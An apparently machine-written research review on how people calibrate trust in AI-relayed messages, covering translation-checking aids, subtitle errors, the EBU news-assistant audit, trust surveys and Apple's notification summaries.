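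Kadoma and colleagues didn't ask whether viewers consciously blamed the speaker for the errors. Conflicting subtitles are distracting, and a viewer who has struggled to follow a talk may call the speaker unclear without thinking that he wrote "relief worker" for "lead recruiter". Clarity and knowledge are only part of trustworthiness. The content rating included whether the message felt genuine, which is closer to trust, and this too was lower with faulty subtitles.

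In an earlier experiment, Seoyoung Kim and colleagues (2024) found that recognition errors didn't affect ratings of speakers or their content. They compared different people with different accents, so differences in appearance and manner may have hidden an effect of the subtitles. The newer experiment was better controlled, but each participant saw good and bad subtitles within minutes of each other, which probably made the errors stand out.

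The same errors lowered speakers' ratings by about the same amount whichever accent they had. But speech recognisers make more errors with some accents and dialects, so the harm can still be unequal in practice. A job applicant whose recorded interview has worse subtitles could get a lower rating even from a recruiter who has no bias against her accent. The experiment doesn't cover deaf viewers, who can't compare the subtitles with the voice and might penalise her more or not notice the errors at all.

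### Predicting trust in the sender

Poor fidelity can therefore lower a speaker's standing, which can also fall when fidelity is high. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, all three groups read identical emails, which would have scored perfectly on a fidelity metric that compared them with the senders' original words. Readers still trusted the senders less when they believed that AI had helped.

To predict trust in a sender, a researcher would also need to know whether the recipient thinks AI was involved, how much of the message she attributes to it, and whether she expected the sender to make a personal effort. For example, if an AI tool reworded an apology without losing any of its meaning, the recipient could agree that the message was accurate and still think less of the sender.

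## Studies of practice, feedback and checking aids

Recipients have to notice that a message is bad before they can blame the sender or the software for it. Most participants in the experiments so far were poor at noticing bad messages, but they usually had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar system and nothing to check its output with. Practice might help, and so might a checking aid, such as a second translation or a program that marks doubtful words.

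### Learning from consequences

Practice seems to help only when people find out they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions with an AI assistant, on subjects such as physics and probability. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of such questions right. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two kinds of assistant were about equally persuasive.

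The problem is probably worse for relayed messages than for the advice these assistants gave. Someone who realises that an assistant is always wrong about two-option questions can choose the other option, but someone who realises that a translation is wrong still doesn't know what the original said.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes trust in language models as a loop in which people decide whether to trust an answer, act on it, evaluate the outcome and adjust their trust. Recipients of relayed messages often can't evaluate the outcome, because nobody tells them what the sender wrote.

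The speech-translation game that Han and colleagues designed provides that outcome. Its 45 players could pay to replace a doubtful sentence, and they lost points if they kept one that made the question-answering program fail. The researchers chose difficult material. Of the 16 French passages, 11 had an error that caused a wrong answer, and these were mostly about sport. The five sound passages were mostly about science. Accepting every machine translation would have scored −6 points, and perfect play roughly 160. Players averaged 45 points, and the program answered 67.5% of the questions correctly.

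Players improved as they went on, but not equally:

| Average change with each passage | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, percentage points | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Points earned | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A gain of 1.5 percentage points per passage adds up to more than 20 points over the game. Players with basic French gained more slowly, and their scores did not improve. Han and colleagues think these players avoided penalties by ordering more professional translations, which lowered their scores as much as avoiding the penalties raised them. In signal detection terms, the players made their cut-off stricter without getting better at telling good sentences from bad ones.

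The difference between the language groups is uncertain, because only 13 players had basic French and 18 had intermediate. The 95% interval for each group's gain in accuracy, by a rough calculation from these numbers, extends more than a percentage point either side of the estimate, so the groups may have learned at the same rate.

Players learned mainly from visible signs of error. The number of points they missed through bad choices fell fastest on passages with incomplete or unnatural English. When Han and colleagues asked what players had learned to look for, the most common answer was unnatural literal translation. Players did worst on errors related to the topic, although they knew that every passage would be about sport or science. This kind of practice may therefore help little with a translator that writes fluent English.

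Some of the improvement may also have come from players growing more suspicious of all passages. Missed points fell faster on every type of faulty passage than across all passages combined, which suggests that players did worse on the sound passages over time. Learning that the translator was usually wrong helped players in the game, but it would prepare them poorly for a translator that is usually right.

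### When one error counts for more than another

Two systems that make the same number of errors can lose different amounts of trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a series of 14 images, each with an AI's classification. Participants played either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was either mild or severe, according to ratings from a separate group of people.

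Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.72 when the AI ended with a severe error and 3.35 when it ended with a mild one, although it had been right 13 times out of 14 in both cases. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Participants could still have been well calibrated, because treating a harmless image as a military threat could have terrible consequences.

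The evidence that timing matters is weaker. In the military setting, participants who saw a severe error at the end trusted the AI significantly less than those who saw a mild error or none, but the significant results don't include a comparison with participants who saw an equally severe error earlier. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the effect of timing on its own was still barely significant, but its interaction with severity no longer was (*p* = 0.08). In the social media setting, they found no significant differences between individual groups. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed fairly large effects.

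The experiment used image classifiers, not relayed messages, and participants could see for themselves that a harmless image had been flagged. A translation error affects trust in this way only if the reader discovers it. If the result carries over to translation, users who discovered a translator's serious error this morning may lose more trust in it than in an equally inaccurate translator whose error they discovered last month, because they have had time to see the second one recover.

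### Four ways to check a translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested aids for people deciding whether to share a translation they can't read. Their 72 participants, all English speakers with little or no Spanish, saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person, once without help and again with one of four aids. Bilingual annotators judged half of the translations safe to share.

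Suppose the English is "Do not take the tablets before eating" and the Spanish leaves out "not". The aids would work like this:

- **Error highlights.** A program that estimates translation quality marks suspicious words in the Spanish, with a colour for how serious each error seems.
- **Explanation.** A language model compares the two texts and assesses the translation in one or two sentences of English.
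- **Backtranslation.** Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English, giving "Take the tablets before eating".
- **Question table.** A language model writes questions about the English sentence, such as "Should you take the tablets before eating?", and answers them from both the original and the backtranslation. The answers appear in orange if they match and in blue if they don't.

The table below gives the results. The d′ values, which measure how well participants told safe translations from unsafe ones, are calculated from the published counts.

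| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right decision changed to wrong | Wrong decision kept | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Backtranslations and question tables raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, roughly twice as much as highlights or explanations did. Ki and colleagues call changing a right decision to a wrong one over-reliance, and sticking with a wrong decision under-reliance. Both terms therefore describe how participants used the aid rather than the translation. Explanations caused the most over-reliance, perhaps because a confident assessment in plain English is easy to follow even when it is mistaken.

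They also measured appropriate reliance with a score that takes confidence into account. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each decision counted as confidence divided by 5, positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong. The average rose significantly with every aid except highlights, most of all with the question table, from 0.28 to 0.49. But someone with accuracy *a* and the same confidence *c* every time would score

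$$(2a - 1) \times \frac{c}{5}$$

Someone who is right more than half the time can raise her score just by feeling surer about everything. That doesn't seem to have happened much here, since the gains in accuracy explain nearly all of the increase. But this also means the score adds little about calibration to what accuracy already shows.

Ki and colleagues conclude that the question table was the best aid overall, but its users already scored higher before they saw it, and backtranslation improved accuracy and d′ about as much as the table did. The study had no group that looked at each translation again without an aid, so part of every gain may come from taking a second look.

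Even with the question table, participants judged about 31% of the unsafe translations safe to share. Like a sender, they could read the original but not the translation. A Spanish-speaking neighbour who receives the message can read the translation but not the English original, so an English backtranslation would not help her.

### Why highlights disappointed

The obvious explanation is that Ki and colleagues' participants couldn't read the highlighted words. One complained that it was pointless to be told something was wrong without being told what it meant. Users of highlights also reported the most mental effort, 4.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4 for the other aids.

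There are at least two other possible reasons. First, half of the safe translations contained small errors that the researchers had included on purpose, such as a changed word order. A program could correctly highlight one of these and lead a participant to reject a translation that was good enough to share. Second, such programs make many mistakes. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) note that the best entries in a 2023 competition to find translation errors scored below 0.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a program finds with the share of its marks that are right. For example, a program that finds 30% of the errors and is right in 30% of its marks has an F1 of 0.3. When Ki and colleagues' program found nothing, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which could have reassured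 them about a dangerous translation.

Highlights raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and explanations by 5.9, but only the gain from explanations was statistically significant. Because the two gains are nearly the same, this is little evidence that explanations help more than highlights.

Han and colleagues' game shows what happens when people can read the highlighted words. One third of the players saw highlights on the English translations, another third saw an automatic French transcript under the audio, and the rest had no aid:

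| | No aid | Transcript | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Average final score | 46.9 | 49.8 | 38.5 |

Players with highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest scores, because they often gave up points to replace any sentence that contained a highlight. They relied too much on the highlights and so too little on the translations, many of which were good enough. The highlights were probably better than highlights in real use would be, since the program could compare each translation with a correct English text, which people who need a translation don't have.

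A transcript can also help a reader with some French see where the translation went wrong, if the recogniser has written down a French word that only sounds like the one the speaker used. This may be why players with intermediate French did better with transcripts, averaging 56.7 points against 30.0 without an aid. Fluent players did worse with them (54.2 against 71.0), and Han and colleagues suggest that these players read the transcript instead of listening carefully.

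These comparisons involve only five or six people in each group. The difference for intermediate players was statistically significant, but one or two unusually good players could have produced much of it. Because the final score covers the whole game, it shows that some players did better with transcripts, but not that they learned faster.

### A second translation

An aid can also give readers another translation to compare and leave the judgement to them. Martindale and Carpuat tested this with 26 American intelligence analysts who regularly use machine translation to decide which foreign-language texts to send to a human translator. The analysts read comments from Persian news sites about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. They judged whether each comment was relevant, whom it was about and whether it was favourable.

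Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, and 14 saw two from different systems. For half of the tasks, both groups also saw a translation from an older rule-based system. These translations read badly, but each word or phrase comes from a dictionary.

A second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement of relevance by 2.26. An analyst who was right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Adding the rule-based translation instead would raise the 75% to 82%, and adding both would raise it to 84%, so more text was not always better. None of the additions significantly improved judgements about whether a comment was favourable, which require a closer understanding of what the writer meant.

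Comparing two systems' translations helps because both are less likely to make the same mistake than one is to make any mistake. Suppose each system translates a detail correctly 80% of the time, both are right 70% of the time, and both give the same wrong meaning 5% of the time. They then agree in 75% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (70/75). When they disagree, the reader knows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

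The choice of comments favoured the second translation. The researchers made sure that at least two of the about 15 comments in each task had a potentially misleading translation from the first system and an adequate one from the second. In ordinary use, the second translation may more often repeat the first one's error, or add nothing because the first was already fine.

Analysts who saw two neural translations were also more confident. Martindale and Carpuat argue that they were not overconfident, because their confidence still predicted which judgements were correct. That is good evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, since people can be more confident when they are right and still be too confident overall.

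How safe analysts felt relying on the aids did not closely match the gains in accuracy. Fewer than half felt safe relying on any single system, 65% felt safe with two neural translations, and 73% felt safe with one neural and one rule-based translation. Yet adding a second neural translation had a larger estimated effect on judgements of relevance than adding a rule-based one.

### The source, an extract or a verdict

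Readers who understand the original can check a message against it, but this takes time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much time people save with a shorter aid, and what they miss. Their 162 participants checked 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, so they were similar to very short summaries. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

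One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a search program found most relevant to the answer, and the last had a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The table includes two rows calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
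| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with the AI explanation caught far fewer of the wrong answers. They lost little accuracy because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. If half the answers had been wrong, the same rates of accepting right answers and catching wrong ones would give an accuracy of 69% with the explanation and 82% with the full article.

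The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a checker biased towards approval, and the explanations don't fairly represent what an AI checker can do. Participants responded much as they would have to a good checker. They trusted the explanations as much as the first group trusted the article (5.7 out of 7 in both cases). They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, although its answers were no better.

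As a rough estimate from this experiment, people checking 100 answers with the full article would spend about 34 minutes longer than people with the explanations, catch about ten more errors and wrongly reject about five more correct answers. People with the three paragraphs would spend about 13 minutes longer than people with the explanations, catch 12 more errors and wrongly reject about ten more correct answers. Reading the article was also more work, with an average workload of 11.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.7 for the paragraphs and 9.5 for the explanations.

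The paragraphs seem to offer the best trade-off, but they can leave out important information. When an answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was highest with the full article, although Irons and colleagues could not rule out that its lead over the paragraphs was due to chance.

A message can be hard to judge even when the user has the original. Mao and colleagues use the term "evaluability gap" for cases where users can see the source but can't recognise what the output kept or changed. Their participants gave an overall rating to translations of difficult prose. Irons and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because they could look in the article for one particular fact.

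### When the aid is wrong

Backtranslation can hide an error by reversing it. Suppose an English message about a river mentions "the bank", and the Spanish version has *banco*, which means a financial bank or a bench. A program may translate *banco* back as "bank", so the sender sees her own word and assumes the translation is correct. A faithful Spanish sentence can also come back as odd English and make her doubt the translation. The question table takes its answers from the backtranslation, so it can also hide real errors and suggest false ones.

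Results from earlier studies of backtranslation were mixed. According to Ki and colleagues, a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues found that backtranslation made users more confident in translations without making their decisions more accurate. A 2023 study by Mehandru and colleagues found that it helped people catch critical errors in medical translations better than a quality score did.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in daily life than in these experiments, which contained far more errors than usual. Important errors appeared in 69% of items in Han and colleagues' game, 50% in Ki and colleagues' test and 30% in Irons and colleagues' experiment. In Martindale and Carpuat's older count of competition entries, only about 1% of translated segments were misleading.

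Suppose that 10 of 1,000 translations are misleading. A program that flags 60% of the misleading ones and 10% of the others would flag 6 misleading translations and 99 sound ones. Only about one warning in 17 would be justified. If half of the translations were misleading, the same program would flag 300 misleading ones and 50 sound ones, so six warnings in seven would be justified. A user who took every warning seriously would do well in the experiment but waste a lot of time in everyday use. She might reasonably learn to ignore all warnings, including the few justified ones.

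### Hiding doubtful content

A program that can identify doubtful claims could also remove them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read AI-written biographies of little-known people. Human fact-checkers judged an average of 43% of the claims in each biography to be wrong. Participants read one of five versions. One was unmarked, one had the wrong claims highlighted in orange, and one had the correct claims highlighted in blue. The fourth had "[..]" in place of the wrong claims, and the fifth had vaguer versions of them, so that "Paris in 1950" might become "another country in the 1950s".

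After each biography, participants judged whether a related statement was true. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| | Unmarked | Wrong claims marked | Correct claims marked | Wrong claims removed | Wrong claims made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Correct judgements | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

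Participants who saw the version with the wrong claims missing or vague trusted the AI more than those who saw any of the other three versions. They also made significantly more correct judgements than people who saw the wrong claims marked, but not significantly more than people who saw the unmarked text. The differences in how often people opened the link could be due to chance.

Participants rated the edited biographies as more correct, and this higher trust was reasonable because the researchers had used the fact-checkers' labels to remove real errors. The result therefore doesn't show that hiding errors makes people trust a system more than they should. The experiment also doesn't show whether removing accurate text would raise trust.

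The correct judgements are also weaker evidence of calibration than they seem. The statements came from the claims in the original biography. Where the researchers had removed every wrong claim, any statement still in the text was true and any missing one was false. A participant who noticed this could judge every statement correctly without knowing anything about the person or having well-calibrated trust in the AI.

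An imperfect program would leave some wrong claims. For example, if a biography had 57 true claims and 43 false ones, a program that removed 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones would leave about 51 true claims and 17 false ones. A quarter of the remaining claims would be wrong, and nothing would show the reader which ones. If the reader's trust rose as much as participants' trust did in the experiment, part of that increase would not be justified by the improvement in accuracy.

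Do and Geyer acknowledge that they assumed accurate fact-checking. Researchers could test whether removing text calibrates readers' trust or only raises it by comparing programs that remove text with different degrees of accuracy. If trust rose equally for all the programs, removal would only be raising it. If trust rose more for the programs that left fewer errors, readers would be responding at least partly to the quality of the result.

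Removing doubtful content is riskier for relayed messages than for AI-written biographies. Deleting a false claim from a biography loses nothing of value, but deleting a badly translated sentence omits something the sender really said. For example, a caption program might assign low confidence to the word "not" when a doctor says "you should not take the tablets before eating". If it marked the word as doubtful, the patient would know to ask, but if it silently removed the word, the patient would read a clear instruction to do the opposite of what the doctor said.

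## Audits, usage records and surveys of deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers know which messages are faithful and what each participant thought of them. Hardly anyone has both pieces of information for the AI products people use every day. Journalists audit samples of the output, pollsters ask the public about trust, and a few researchers record what people click. The audits and polls cover different people and different questions, often in different months, so finding both a high error rate and a high level of trust doesn't show that the people who trusted the product encountered its errors.

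News is the best-documented case. AI assistants answer questions about current events by searching the web and rewriting what they find, so each answer is a relayed message that combines several sources.

### The audit of news assistants

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the audit with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

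Journalists from the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning added words that imply a view the source did not express
- whether a non-expert gets enough context.

For each one, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

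| Answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the 45% headline figure. The other three assistants average 34%, and the headline figure weights all four equally although people did not use them equally. In a survey that summer for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 22% of respondents in six countries had used ChatGPT in the past week, far more than had used any other assistant, so ChatGPT's 36% is more relevant to most users than the 45%.

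The 45% figure may include answers that wouldn't mislead anyone, because it counts sourcing issues. A sourcing issue could be a claim that the cited page doesn't support, which is a loss of fidelity, but it could also be a true answer with no source. The rate of accuracy issues is closer to what a reader would care about. It was 20% overall and between 18% and 22% for each assistant.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be inaccurate. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have been faithful to the article, but it was useless to someone asking in 2025. Other answers distorted correct sources. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump had put tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" from Canada and Mexico, but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for the two countries'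 failure to stop fentanyl trafficking. Nothing in Gemini's sentence would make a reader suspicious. By contrast, most readers would notice the contradiction when Copilot told one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and also that he had died in April.

Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". An entailment check would probably pass this misquotation because the two phrases mean much the same.

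The rate of significant issues varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If the rate were 47% for hard questions and 15% for easy ones, someone who asked equal numbers of each would get a faulty answer 31% of the time. For someone who asked nine easy questions for every hard one, the figure would be 18%. Real questions from audiences are a reasonable place to start, but nobody knows how closely these 30 match what an ordinary user asks in a month.

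The judges may also have been stricter than ordinary readers. They were assessing how the assistants treated their own employers' work, and the EBU used the results to argue that publishers should have more control over that work. For example, the Spanish broadcaster objected that ChatGPT had said a French politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". The objection is fair as a point about fidelity, but many readers wouldn't think the difference mattered.

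### Changes between rounds

The BBC had run a similar test by itself in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of 237 in the later round. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is less certain because its interval runs from a small worsening to an improvement of about 13 points.

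Improvement varied by assistant. Gemini's accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, but its sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so a like-for-like comparison might have shown a larger improvement.

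The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% across the whole second audit. This left readers with almost none of the refusals that clearly signal doubt. Journalists at several broadcasters complained that the answers sounded too confident, and the Georgian broadcaster warned of a "dangerous illusion of reliability". The audit did not test readers, so this warning is the journalists' prediction about them, but the effect of confident wording in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues makes it plausible.

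The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. Other teams have run audits since then. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement. If that is becoming the typical failure, users will find it harder to calibrate their trust, because a missing perspective is harder to check than a wrong date.

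### How many people trust AI answers

In their foreword to the audit, Pete Archer of the BBC and Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU compare its results with a survey that Ipsos carried out for the BBC. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 did. Archer and De Tender call this confidence misplaced. Other surveys give very different levels of trust, mainly because they put different questions to different groups:

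| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and Ipsos, 2025 | UK adults | AI's ability to summarise accurately | Just over a third, "completely" |
| Reuters Institute, summer 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers | Those answers | 50% |
| *Digital News Report*, 2026 | Everyone surveyed | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| *Digital News Report*, 2026 | Chatbot users only | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
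| *Generative AI and News Report*, 2026 | People in nine countries who used AI for news | The answers they got | 72% |

The two middle rows for 2026 come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual *Digital News Report*. Only 17% of non-users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users. About 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, so the overall figure of about 20% (0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17) mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't use them for news. Non-users may know the chatbots' faults by reputation, but they can't be judging particular answers.

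Users' higher trust may reflect who chooses to use chatbots rather than good experiences with them. People who distrust chatbots have little reason to use them for news, and some disappointed users will have stopped, so a survey of current users leaves out many of the sceptics. The gap between 44% and 72% among users is harder to explain. The countries were different, and people may find it easier to trust the answers they have personally received than "news from AI chatbots" in general.

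The 72% comes from *AI is becoming an information gateway* by Simon (2026), who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The audit found a significant issue in 45% of answers, which leaves 55% without one. The 17-point gap between 72% and 55% doesn't measure excess trust, because 72% is a share of people and 55% is a share of answers. A user who thought that 55% of answers were sound might reasonably say that she somewhat trusted them. If every user did the same, 100% would report trust and all of them would be perfectly calibrated. To measure calibration, pollsters would have to ask people how many answers out of 100 they expect to be right, and auditors would have to check answers to those people's own questions.

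The audit also tested older products than the ones Simon's respondents described in 2026. It covered the assistants of mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The respondents' trust could be more justified than the 2025 error rate suggests, or the newer products' errors could be harder to notice.

Reported trust is also a poor guide to reliance here. When Simon and his colleagues asked why people used AI, 64% said it gave them answers faster and more easily, and only 21% said its information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. Some people also see AI summaries without choosing to. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of American adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they saw such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. The shopping and search experiments showed that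 a summary can influence people who say they gave it little weight.

### Whether the worst assistant is trusted least

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey can be compared more directly with the audit, because its questions named individual assistants and it ran from 5 June to 15 July, just after the audit. On average across six countries, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, 12% trusted Copilot and fewer than 10% trusted Perplexity. Gemini ranked second for trust despite having by far the worst audit results, and Perplexity ranked last despite having the best.

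This is mostly a ranking of fame. Many people had never heard of Perplexity, and nobody trusts a product they haven't heard of. The Reuters Institute also reports the gap between the shares who trusted and distrusted each assistant, which makes it possible to set aside everyone without a view:

| | Significant issues in the audit | Trust it | Distrust it (calculated) | Trust, among those with a view |
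|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 29% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini | 76% | 18% | 11% | 62% |
| Copilot | 37% | 12% | 7% | 63% |
| Meta AI | Not audited | 12% | 16% | 43% |

Among people with an opinion, trust in the three audited assistants was almost identical, although Gemini had twice as many answers with significant issues as the other two. Rounding could move Copilot's figure by three or four points either way, but it couldn't hide a difference that large. The low figure for Meta AI shows that people distinguished between brands, though they may have been thinking of Meta's social networks when they answered.

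So the audit's overall score didn't predict trust. The accuracy score might have, but only in the sense that accuracy and trust both barely differed between the assistants. Nearly all of Gemini's disadvantage was in sourcing, so people who judged the three assistants by whether their answers turned out to be true would have had little reason to rank Gemini lower. They would have had to examine the sources. The survey was also about trust in general, so many respondents may never have asked an assistant about news.

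Four assistants are also too few for a correlation to be strong evidence. If trust had no connection with quality, the two rankings would still match perfectly one time in 24. A better test would compare many products, or follow one product before and after a large change in its error rate, and survey only people who had used the product they rated.

### How often people open the sources

People can discover a sourcing problem only if they open the source. In the 2025 survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure for ChatGPT, with one in four users saying they click through.

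In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

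The Reuters Institute describes its survey as broadly in line with this tracking, but the results seem further apart than that. Even if people who answered "always or often" clicked only half the time, those who answered "sometimes" clicked one time in ten, and the rest never clicked, people would open a link after about 20% of AI answers, twenty times the recorded rate. The two studies cover different countries, and some people may have counted a click on an ordinary search result as opening a source. People probably also remember the searches that mattered to them, when they did check, and forget the many others when they only wanted a quick answer.

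At such rates, almost nobody could learn that one assistant's sources are worse than another's. If 72% of answers had a bad source, as with Gemini, a user who opened a source after one answer in 100 would find a bad one about every 140 answers. If 24% did, as with ChatGPT, it would take more than 400. Someone who checked one answer in ten would need about 14 and 42 answers, and might notice the difference within a few weeks. These figures are rough, because the 1% rate comes from Google's search page, not the assistants in the audit, and because users can see without clicking that an answer has no sources.

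In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. Ding and colleagues found the opposite in their citation experiment, where participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they had checked. Both findings can be true, because a person may check the particular answers she doubts, while people who distrust AI answers altogether may skip both the answers and their links. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who trust the answers click to learn more, or that they came to trust the answers because the sources matched.

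Clicking through may be more common among people who use chatbots for news. In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, while only 9% in the same countries used chatbots for news. If these self-reports are accurate, between a third and a half of those users always or often click through. Of those who clicked through from chatbots, 51% wanted more detail, compared with 59% of those who clicked from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source, according to the Reuters Institute.

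A cited source can also make people trust an answer more even if they never open it. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news organisations named in them. An assistant that attributes a false claim to the BBC would then gain trust that the BBC had earned. The assistant's errors may also reduce trust in the news organisation. In the BBC's survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, much as viewers in Kadoma and colleagues' experiment rated a speaker lower because of faulty subtitles. However, the adults in the BBC's survey were predicting their own reactions, and participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study were poor at predicting how they would respond to a disclosure of AI help.

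### Apple's notification summaries

Some of Apple's summaries of news notifications attributed false claims to news publishers. When several notifications arrived from one app, newer iPhones condensed them into a line or two on the lock screen, under that app's name and icon. In December 2024, a summary of BBC notifications said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. A few weeks earlier, a summary of *New York Times* notifications had read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

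The BBC complained to Apple. In January 2025, after another summary declared the darts player Luke Littler world champion hours before he played the final, Apple said it would make clearer which notifications were summaries. Later that month it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back in September 2025 with a new version of its operating system, as an opt-in feature with a warning that summarising could change the meaning of a headline.

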